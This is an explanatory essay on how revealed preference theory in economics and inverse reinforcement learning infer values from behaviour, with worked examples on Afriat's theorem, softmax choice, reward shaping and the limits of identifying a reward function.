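# Revealed preference and the limits of inferring human values from behaviour

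## The assumption that choices reveal preferences

Revealed preference is the inference that a person who chooses one thing when another was available prefers the thing chosen. Economists have relied on it since the 1930s to work out what consumers want from what they buy, and then to judge whether a tax or a regulation leaves people better off. Computer scientists rely on it in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers an agent's goals from a record of its actions. Researchers in both fields need to know whether watching everything a person does would be enough to tell what the person values.

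Someone who orders cake every afternoon may love cake, may be trying to give up sugar and failing, or may always point at the first item on the menu. The waiter sees the same orders in each case. To infer that the customer likes cake, the waiter has to assume something about how the customer's wants lead to orders. The usual assumption is that people choose what they like best.

### Samuelson's programme

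Nineteenth-century economists explained demand by utility, the amount of satisfaction a good gives its buyer. Nobody could measure utility, and later theorists dropped their assumptions about it one by one. By the 1930s the most modern of them used only indifference curves, which join the combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally well.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, objected in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* that this retreat was incomplete. Economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but introspection was no better a guide to how indifference curves slope. Much of even the newest analysis, he wrote, "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from prices and the bundle of goods that the consumer buys at those prices, both of which an observer can record.

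Ten years later, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*, Samuelson described the consumer as a guinea-pig who reveals his preference pattern by his market behaviour, "if there is such a consistent pattern". He also proved that a consumer's purchases of two goods, observed in enough well-chosen price situations, trace out a curve equivalent to the old indifference curve. Ian Little of Oxford had proved this earlier by a different method. The programme thus used purchases to recover the indifference curve, which Samuelson had previously questioned.

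Historians disagree about how much of utility theory Samuelson wanted to discard. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects the common view that the young Samuelson was a behaviourist trying to remove utility from economics. He argues that Samuelson advocated ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another, from about the middle of 1938. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that revealed preference was always a broad programme with sharply different versions, rather than a single theory.

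The word "preference" has different meanings in different versions of the claim that choices reveal preferences. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a study of the economist and philosopher, contrasts classical utility theory, in which choices follow from preferences, with revealed preference theory, in which choice comes first and a preference ordering is a formal representation of it. In the second theory, choices reveal preferences more or less by definition, and learning someone's preferences tells an observer only how that person chooses. If a preference is instead something in the chooser's mind, the claim can be false.

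### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

Samuelson's proviso about a consistent pattern is the part an observer can test. In 1938 he introduced a test for it, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, as stated in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), a buyer who has revealed a preference for bundle x over bundle y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

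Suppose a household buys bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a litre of milk costs 2, and the household buys two loaves and four litres for 10. It could have bought four loaves and two litres for 8. On Tuesday a loaf costs 2 and a litre costs 1, and the household buys four loaves and two litres, again for 10, although Monday's bundle would have cost 8. If choices reveal preferences, the household preferred the bundle with more milk on Monday and the bundle with more bread on Tuesday. Indifference can't explain these choices, because an indifferent buyer could have bought the cheaper bundle each day and spent the remaining 2 on more bread or milk. If the household prefers more to less, no stable preference is consistent with both purchases.

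Checking pairs of choices is not enough in general. A buyer might reveal a preference for x over y, for y over z and for z over x, and every pair taken alone would pass. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which forbids cycles of any length. He and Samuelson both assumed that the economist can see a whole demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat asked what follows from a finite list of purchases.

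His answer uses a slightly weaker condition, which economists now call the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A buyer reveals a preference for $x_t$, the bundle bought on occasion $t$, over every bundle that would have cost no more on that occasion, and a strict preference over every bundle that would have cost less. Under the generalised axiom, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, the buyer never reveals a strict preference for the last bundle over the first. Unlike the strong axiom, it allows ties.

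Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with more goods will satisfy the axiom, since otherwise some bundle would have to be better than itself. Afriat's theorem proves the converse. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives every bundle bought at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could afford. ("Concave" means, roughly, that further helpings add less and less.) Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the axiom is the only consequence utility maximisation has for such data.

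The theorem also comes with a recipe. The axiom holds exactly when one can find a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

Here $p_t \cdot x$ is the cost of bundle $x$ at the prices of occasion $t$. Demuynck and Hjertstrand read $u_t$ as the utility the buyer reached on that occasion and $\lambda_t$ as the extra utility that a little more income would have brought. Given such numbers, a utility function that fits is

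$$U(x) = \min_t \left[ u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \right].$$

This works because no bundle the buyer could afford on occasion $t$ has a higher $U$ than the one bought, $x_t$. Any affordable bundle cost no more than $x_t$, so the term for that occasion is at most $u_t$, and so is $U$, which is the smallest of the terms. For $x_t$ itself, $U$ is exactly $u_t$, because the inequalities keep all the other terms from falling below it.

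The recipe fails for the household above, as it should. At Monday's prices, Tuesday's bundle costs 2 less than Monday's, and at Tuesday's prices, Monday's bundle costs 2 less than Tuesday's. The inequalities become $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which no positive $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ satisfy.

Now take a neighbour who does the reverse, buying the bread-heavy bundle on Monday, when bread is cheap, and the milk-heavy one on Tuesday, when milk is cheap. Each purchase costs 8, and the other bundle would have cost 10. The inequalities are then $u_2 \le u_1 + 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 + 2\lambda_2$, which have many solutions. With both $\lambda$s set to 1, any two utilities no more than 2 apart satisfy them. If $u_1 = u_2 = 0$, the neighbour is indifferent between the bundles. If $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$,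 the neighbour prefers the bread-heavy bundle, and swapping the numbers reverses the ranking. All of these functions fit the purchases perfectly, but they differ on which bundle the neighbour would rather have as a gift.

So the theorem gives some utility function that fits, but it doesn't guarantee that this function is the neighbour's own or that its numbers measure how well off anyone is. More purchases would narrow the set of candidates, but as long as prices are fixed per unit, some features can't be tested however the budgets vary. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that continuity and concavity are untestable in this setting, because if the purchases fit any utility function under which the buyer can never be completely satisfied, they also fit a continuous and concave one.

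That exception depends on an easily overlooked assumption. Dziewulski and colleagues note that, without some restriction on preferences, utility maximisation has no testable consequences. A constant function, on which the buyer is indifferent among all bundles, fits every possible list of purchases, including the inconsistent household's. The axioms can be tested only if the economist assumes that, for any bundle, some small change would be an improvement. This assumption is mild and probably right for shopping, but it concerns what the buyer wants and is made before any data are examined. Under it, people's choices can fail the test, and they often did in a controlled experiment by Sippel, whose subjects consumed what they chose.

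### Consistency, causation and welfare

People who say that choices reveal preferences may mean that a person's choices are consistent, so that a single ranking of the options describes them all. They may mean that preferences cause the choices, meaning that the chooser has a liking or judgement in mind and acts on it. Or they may mean that satisfying those preferences is good for the chooser. An economist who uses market data to judge a policy usually needs all three claims to hold, but Afriat's test checks only for consistency.

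Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, use two terms to separate consistency from causation. Behavioural preferences are the ranking that describes a person's choices, and mental preferences are the person's attitudes towards the options. They imagine somebody who knows what would make him happy but always chooses what will make him least happy, because of a fault in his "operating system" or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are perfectly consistent, so a ranking describes them, but that ranking is the reverse of his mental preferences.

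That case is deliberately extreme. They also give a more ordinary example, in which a manager receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks the top one without reading either. An observer who thinks of the options as candidates will conclude that the manager prefers candidate A, when the manager actually prefers whichever file is on top.

People can also choose consistently without ranking their options. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, cites a result by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti about people who choose by checklist. A shopper who wants a phone might keep only those under a certain price, then those with a good camera, then the small ones, until one remains. The shopper never weighs one phone against another, yet the choices satisfy the weak axiom and a utility function represents them. The function correctly describes the shopper's behaviour, but there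 are no "true" preferences underneath it to find.

Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another available hotel, then picks a favourite from those left. Suppose the traveller likes hotel C better than A, and A better than B, but B has more stars and a lower price than C. Offered A and C, the traveller takes C. Offered all three, the traveller rules out C because of B and takes A. Adding B, which the traveller likes least, changes the choice from C to A, so no single ranking describes the traveller's choices. But the procedure is orderly, and an economist who knows its form can work out from the choices both what the traveller eliminates and what the traveller favours. This requires a rule of inference suited to the procedure. The usual inference, that someone who chose A prefers A, is also suited to a particular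 procedure, in which people rank all the options and take the top one.

Sen (1973) raised the philosophical objection early, arguing in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that the word "reveal" makes sense only if there is something for behaviour to reveal, and that the theory therefore still depended on mental states. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* draws out a consequence of Sen's argument. If there is an inner state behind behaviour, whether the behaviour expresses it is an open, empirical question. People may have strategic reasons to act in ways that don't express their preferences, and one of their preferences may be to conceal the others.

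Sen's own example was the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each care only about the length of their own sentence. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose they stay silent because they follow a code of never letting a partner down. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each cares about the other, which is false. They satisfy their actual preferences better by acting as if they had different ones. One can reply that the code is itself a preference, and that the observer has described the options too narrowly. But the same reply can be made about any behaviour, and someone who always makes it is again treating preference as a summary of choice.

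Even if preferences do cause choices, it does not follow that satisfying them is good for the chooser. A man who wrongly believes that his tap water is poisoned prefers bottled water and buys it for that reason, but it does him no good. A woman who gives a large sum to strangers may get what she wants and still be worse off.

Economists defer to people's choices for different reasons, and Bernheim lists three: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference may improve well-being by promoting better governance, or choice may deserve respect in its own right. Only the first requires choices to track what is good for the chooser. Someone who fears how officials would use the power to overrule citizens can defer to people's choices while believing that many of them are mistakes.

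Choices do not provide enough information to apply even the most modest standard in welfare economics, Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto-inefficient if some other outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Rubinstein and Salant consider, in effect, two friends who would both rather meet in the park than in the café, but would rather meet in either than miss each other. If each expects the other at the café, both go there, and neither has a reason to change. This outcome is inefficient because both would prefer to meet in the park. But neither friend can choose between "both at the park" and "both at the café", since neither controls where the other goes, so no choice in this situation reveals that preference.

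### Choices that change later choices

Unlike separate purchases of bread and milk, much of what people do comes in sequences, where an action today changes the options tomorrow. Economists and computer scientists both model these sequences as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function, the machine-learning counterpart of utility, assigns to each state and action a number for how good it is for the agent. The agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor, which is between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

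For example, suppose a freelance translator is either rested or tired each morning, and either works or takes the day off. Working always leaves the translator tired the next morning, and a day off always leaves the translator rested. The reward is 4 for working when rested, 1 for working when tired and 0 for a day off.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Work when rested, take the day off when tired" is a policy. Whether it is the best one depends on the discount factor, γ. Starting tired, alternating days off with work yields 4γ + 4γ³ + 4γ⁵ + … = 4γ/(1 − γ²), while working every day yields 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Taking days off is better when 4γ/(1 + γ) > 1, which means γ > 1/3. A translator with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore takes days off when tired, and one with a discount factor of 0.2 works every day.

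An observer who learns the translator's whole policy, which is to work in both states, can explain it in at least two ways. On the account just given, working tired is worth 1 and the translator discounts steeply, with a discount factor of 0.2. On another account, the translator rather enjoys working tired, so that it is worth 3, and looks well ahead, with a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy in every state is the same on both accounts, so another ten years of watching would not distinguish them. Accounts that predict exactly the same behaviour are called observationally equivalent.

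A quantity is identified if ideal, unlimited data would determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. The reward for working tired is not identified here. The same behaviour implies that working tired is worth at least about 1.9 if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but only at least about 0.7 if the observer assumes a factor of 0.2.

A friend who wanted to help would need to know which account is true. Taking every other day off would raise the translator's average daily reward from 1 to 2 if working tired is worth 1, but would cut it from 3 to 2 if working tired is worth 3. If the translator does discount steeply, the friend would still have to decide whether that is a mistake to correct or just how this person values the future. The friend could not settle either question from the record of days worked.

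## How inverse reinforcement learning came to share the assumption

Working out the translator's reward from the days worked is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that maximises that reward, usually by trial and error. IRL starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour the best available. This only makes sense if the behaviour serves the agent's goals reasonably well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the usual evidence about an unknown reward as "a log of decisions made by someone who knew what they were doing".

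Computer scientists named the problem inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, sixty years after Samuelson's first paper on revealed preference. They may have taken the assumption of a competent chooser from economics, in which case they could have taken the objections of Sen and others too, or they may have reached it on their own and had to rediscover those objections.

### Controllers, commuters and bus engines

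In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Suppose an autopilot turns a ship's rudder in proportion to how far the ship is off course. A designer might penalise the square of the course error and the square of the rudder movement. Kalman's question is then which weights on the two penalties would make this autopilot the best possible, and answering it doesn't require believing that the autopilot wants anything.

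Economists asked similar questions about people and firms in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues mention Keeney and Raiffa, who in 1976 studied decisions with immediate outcomes, and Sargent, who in 1978 studied a firm's demand for labour over time.

Daniel McFadden tried to explain why people who look identical to an economist often choose differently, and why the same commuter may drive on Tuesday and take the bus on Wednesday. In his random utility model of 1973, the utility of each option has a part that the economist can calculate, for example from the fare and the journey time, and a part that only the commuter knows about, such as a heavy bag or a wish to read. The commuter still takes the better option every time, but the choices look random to the economist, who can't see the second part.

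John Rust extended this model to sequences of choices in 1987. He studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of course notes, describes how each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine and did routine maintenance or paid a large sum to replace it. Rust wanted to find the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions the best ones. If he had assumed that he could see everything Zurcher saw, his model would have predicted the same decision for every bus in the same state, and a single exception would have refuted it. He therefore gave the reward for each action an extra term that only Zurcher knew.

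Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The outer loop sets trial values for the costs, and the inner loop computes what a manager with those costs would do in every state, which gives the probability of the decisions Zurcher actually made. The outer loop then adjusts the costs to raise that probability, and the process repeats until no adjustment raises it further.

Economists call such models dynamic discrete choice models and use them to judge policies that nobody has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey co-written by the Rust of the bus study, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom changed the rate, so past data provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred motorists' preferences from how they owned and traded cars, then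 simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The finding that most citizens could be better off depends on the assumption that motorists' choices reveal what is good for them.

### Russell's proposal and the first algorithms

Russell (1998) introduced IRL to machine learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. His references include Keeney and Raiffa's book, Sargent's paper on labour demand, and a 1994 paper by Rust. Rust asks in his title whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle for computing the best policy in a Markov decision process. Russell therefore knew that economists had worked on sequential choice and that one had questioned this assumption. He doesn't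 cite Samuelson, Afriat or McFadden. Several of his other references concern animals, including horses' gaits, foraging bees and birdsong.

According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell suggested that one use of IRL could be to supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand.

Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Its abstract builds optimality into the problem, which it defines as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Rawat and Rust quote Ng and Russell's two motivations. One was again to model human and animal learning, and the other was to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain" when its designer can't write down the right reward. For example, an engineer who has no formula for well-scrambled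 eggs can still scramble some while a robot records the movements.

Such a robot could copy the movements. Ng and Russell replied that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy, and Arora and Doshi add that it transfers better. If a bridge closes, a copied route to work may be useless, but a program that has learned the commuter's preference for short, quiet routes can find another one. Economists had a similar reason for wanting to identify preferences. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when the government changes its policy, so a forecast based on the old rules will fail. Cao and colleagues use Lucas's argument to explain why IRL should look for the actual reward rather than any reward that reproduces today's behaviour.

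Many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so Ng and Russell needed a way to choose among them. They chose the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a convenient rule for getting a single answer, but the agent's real reward may not have this property.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng showed how to imitate an expert without identifying the reward the expert is maximising. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features, which for a driver might be speed, distance from the car in front and time spent in the right-hand lane. The value of any policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, with later amounts discounted. If a program's totals match the expert's, it does as well as the expert whatever the weights are. An engineer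 can therefore build a competent driving program without knowing how the expert trades speed against safety.

### From the best action to the probable one

Experts sometimes make mistakes, and they respond to things that aren't on the engineer's list of features. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues criticised the margin methods in 2010 for requiring even a noisy demonstration to beat every alternative. If a taxi driver misses a turning once, no sensible reward makes the whole journey optimal.

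The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that an agent chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(Q(s,b)/\sigma\right)}.$$

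Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax, and econometricians call it the multinomial logit. The positive number $\sigma$ sets how random the choices are. When $\sigma$ is close to zero the agent almost always takes the best action, and when $\sigma$ is very large it takes all actions about equally often. Suppose that, counting later rewards, working on a tired morning is worth 1 to the translator and taking the day off is worth 0. With $\sigma = 1$ the translator works on 73 per cent of such mornings.

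Ramachandran and Amir brought the softmax into IRL in 2007, treating departures from the best action as errors. Ziebart and colleagues derived it in 2008 from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes had set out in 1957. Entropy measures unpredictability, and the principle is to choose the most unpredictable distribution that fits the data, so as not to assume a pattern the data don't support. Ziebart's group applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, according to Rawat and Rust, correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing.

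### Two derivations of one formula

McFadden and Rust had derived the same probabilities by assuming that the agent has tastes the observer can't see. The agent takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is its taste for action $a$ at that moment. The tastes are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a taste is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/\sigma})$, up to a shift that is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.

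To find how often action $a$ wins, suppose the taste for it is $x$ and write $t = e^{-x/\sigma}$. Action $a$ beats a rival $b$ if the taste for $b$ is below $x + Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$, which happens with probability $\exp\left(-t\,e^{(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a))/\sigma}\right)$. The probability that $a$ beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. Because $t$ has density $e^{-t}$, averaging over it gives

$$\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-t \sum_b e^{(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a))/\sigma}\Big)\,dt = \frac{1}{\sum_b e^{(Q(s,b)-Q(s,a))/\sigma}},$$

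where the sum now includes $a$ itself. Multiplying top and bottom by $e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}$ turns this into the softmax.

The agent must also plan for tastes it will have later. If the tastes average zero, the expected value of reaching state $s$, before the agent knows that moment's tastes, is

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\left(Q(s,a)/\sigma\right), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

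Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $p$ the probability of each next state. Together these equations form the smoothed Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ is the largest $Q(s,a)$, and the smoothed version approaches it as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero.

Now remove the private tastes and suppose that the agent picks its probabilities deliberately, with a bonus for unpredictability. In each state it maximises

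$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

which is the expected value of its action plus $\sigma$ times the entropy of its choice. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the expression in square brackets has the same value for every action. Call that value $V(s)$. Then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\sigma\right)$, and because the probabilities add up to one, $V(s)$ must equal $\sigma \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. These are the same choice probabilities and the same smoothed Bellman equation as before.

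Rawat and Rust explain why the two accounts agree. An agent with private tastes takes a normally unattractive action only when its taste for that action is unusually strong. When it takes action $a$, its taste for $a$ averages $-\sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Averaging this over all actions gives exactly the entropy bonus.

Ziebart and colleagues' derivation starts from Abbeel and Ng's features. Among all policies that reproduce the expert's feature totals, it selects the one with the highest entropy, and the weights in the reward function are the multipliers that enforce the match. Their 2008 version measured the entropy of whole paths, which works when the results of actions are certain but makes the inferred agent too willing to take risks when they aren't. The 2010 version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, and this version matches the econometric model. To fit it, a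 program starts with initial weights, solves the smoothed Bellman equation, and raises the weight on any feature whose total is higher for the expert than for the model. This adjustment also increases the probability of the observed choices, so the procedure has the same two loops as Rust's.

The accounts predict the same behaviour but differ on how well off the agent is. On a tired morning the translator works 73 per cent of the time. If private tastes explain the days off, the translator chooses correctly every morning and gets 1.31 on average, because the chosen option comes with a favourable taste. Working every tired morning would yield only 1. If the days off are errors, the translator gets 0.73 on average and would do better by always working. A friend who insisted on work would harm the translator in the first case and help in the second, though the record of mornings would be the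 same in both.

### Borrowed or parallel

Rawat and Rust describe two fields with independent origins that later converged on similar mathematics. Osa and colleagues, in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), write that econometricians reached the softmax policy "from a completely different analysis". The derivations support this account, since Ziebart's group started from Jaynes and Rust from McFadden. The fields stayed apart for a long time. Rawat and Rust note that Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues rederived the softmax policy from Gumbel-distributed tastes in 2024, thirty-seven years after Rust. O'Briant, in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), still described her work as building a bridge between Rust's estimator and the algorithms of Ng, Russell and Abbeel.

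Other papers connect IRL directly to revealed preference. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) places its method in the tradition of Samuelson and Afriat. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies Afriat's question to agents who must spend effort to learn what state they are in. It looks for conditions under which some utility function and cost of attention explain the agent's actions, and it returns every explanation that fits. *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences* uses an inverse Markov decision process to infer patients' preferences from when they accept a liver from a living donor, and it uses the economists' term for these preferences.

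These works borrow from economics, but they came after IRL had its name and its first algorithms. The 1998 references show that IRL was not completely independent of economics, because Russell had read economists who estimated preferences from sequences of decisions. They don't show that he needed economics for the assumption. Reinforcement learning already described an agent as something that maximises reward, and anyone who uses that theory to infer rewards from behaviour has to assume that the observed agent does so too. Most likely, Russell knew of the econometric work, he and his successors developed most of their methods separately, and both fields inherited the rational agent from the theory of optimal decisions.

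### Learning what people want

Russell later made inferring preferences central to his proposals for safe AI. A machine that competently pursues a badly chosen objective can do great damage, just as King Midas suffered when he got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell instead proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which he and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2016, a person and a robot work for the same reward, but the robot doesn't know what that reward is. The person may therefore choose actions that would be inefficient for someone working alone but teach the robot more. The robot still needs a model of how the person's wants lead to actions, and the standard analysis assumes that the person acts optimally.

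Rawat and Rust point out that the success of reinforcement learning casts doubt on this model. Programs trained by reinforcement learning now beat every human at chess and Go, so human players can't be perfect optimisers. They add that few researchers have adapted either field's methods to people with limited powers of reasoning.

Developers of AI assistants rely on a simpler form of the assumption. They show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, and train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. To connect scores with people's choices they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

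$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

where $r$ is the score. This is the softmax with two options and $\sigma = 1$. If people choose A three times out of four, the model puts A's score above B's by $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

That difference could describe people who all slightly prefer A and sometimes misjudge, or a group in which three-quarters strongly prefer A and the rest can't stand it. A developer who reads the disagreement as noise will train the assistant to give everyone A, while one who reads it as a difference in taste might train it to find out which each user prefers.

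### Route choice in Google Maps

The assumption has worked well for predicting how people travel. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used IRL to infer route preferences from Google Maps trips. Travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and an engineer would struggle to set those weights by hand. Rawat and Rust report that the reward function had 360 million parameters, that the data covered 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. They call it the largest published real-world application of IRL they know of.

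Route choice suits the method because the task is narrow. The traveller has a known destination, the options are roads on a map, and taking a turning reliably leads to the next street. Rawat and Rust credit the success of a similar study of taxis in Shanghai partly to this predictability and partly to its modest aim of matching drivers' routes. Researchers can also check the result by holding back some trips and comparing the model's routes with the ones people chose.

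Economists have run an even more demanding check, using a model to predict responses to a policy that nobody in its data had experienced. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a dynamic choice model to the control group of a field experiment and, as Rawat and Rust report, accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

Both checks compare predicted behaviour with actual behaviour. If a driver always avoids the motorway out of habit but would enjoy the faster journey, a model that recommends the back roads still counts as successful. This does little harm with route suggestions, since the driver can ignore them, try another road and compare the journeys.

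## What cannot be inferred even from a perfectly rational chooser

Suppose an observer knows exactly how a person's wants lead to actions, whether the person always takes the best action or takes worse ones with known probabilities. The observer has also watched long enough to learn the person's whole policy. Even this observer, who knows more than any real one, can't work out the person's reward function.

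Even perfectly rational behaviour does not identify a unique reward function, because a reward of zero for every action in every state fits any behaviour. If nothing the agent does affects its total reward, whatever it does is optimal. In lecture slides on Ng and Russell's method, Mario Martin lists the zero reward among the solutions that meet all the method's constraints. The zero reward is the counterpart, for sequential decisions, of the constant utility function that fits every list of purchases. An observer can exclude both by assuming that the agent cares about something.

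Assuming that someone chooses perfectly rationally rules out few explanations of their behaviour. An observer could give a commuter a reward of 1 for doing whatever the commuter does and 0 for anything else, which is close to an example that Cao and colleagues describe. This reward fits the commuter's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict what the commuter will do when a bridge closes. Rewards that look more like real motives can also fit the same behaviour. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of an agent that moves from place A to place B, which may do so because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

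### Potential shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng and two colleagues described a family of equivalent rewards. They wanted to help engineers, who often give a learning program extra rewards for making progress and need to know which extras will leave the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state, called a potential.

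Suppose someone lives each year in town A or town B and has a discount factor of 0.9. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Moving from A to B then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying in B loses 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Moving from B to A loses 10, and staying in A changes nothing.

The new reward function leads to exactly the same behaviour as before, even though it seems to describe a different person, who is thrilled to arrive in B, finds life there slightly unpleasant and hates to leave. The extra rewards cancel whether the person stays in B or returns. Someone who moves to B and stays gains 9 at once, then loses 1 every year, and those losses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 today. Someone who moves to B and returns a year later gains 9 at once and then loses 10, and that loss is also worth 9 today.

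They cancel on every other route too. Over a whole sequence of states the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the first part of each term cancels the second part of the next one. Only the starting state is left, and the agent can't change where it starts. Every plan loses the same amount, so the best plan is still the best.

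*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In a particular environment, though, many more rewards will fit the same behaviour. For example, if the translator has a discount factor of 0.2 and works every day, the reward for working tired could be 0.7, 1 or 100.

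*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of rewards that fit the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally and takes each of its best actions at least sometimes. To construct such a reward, the observer can assign any value to each state. For every action the agent takes, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows must equal the value assigned to the present state. For every other action, the sum must be smaller. All the rewards built this way fit the behaviour, and no others do.

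### What random choices add

A perfectly rational person's choices reveal only which action is best for them, not how much better it is than the alternatives. An observer could also infer the size of that difference if the person followed the softmax rule, because they would choose options of similar value nearly equally often.

To see what remains unknown, take the logarithm of the softmax policy, which gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward must be

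$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows the policy and the transition probabilities but not $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can't be determined from one policy. For any function $V$, the formula gives exactly one reward, and an agent with that reward will have $V$ as its value function and follow the observed policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ free.

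Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) had already worked on this problem in econometrics. Cao and colleagues note that their own result is similar to Magnac and Thesmar's, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls the classical identification result.

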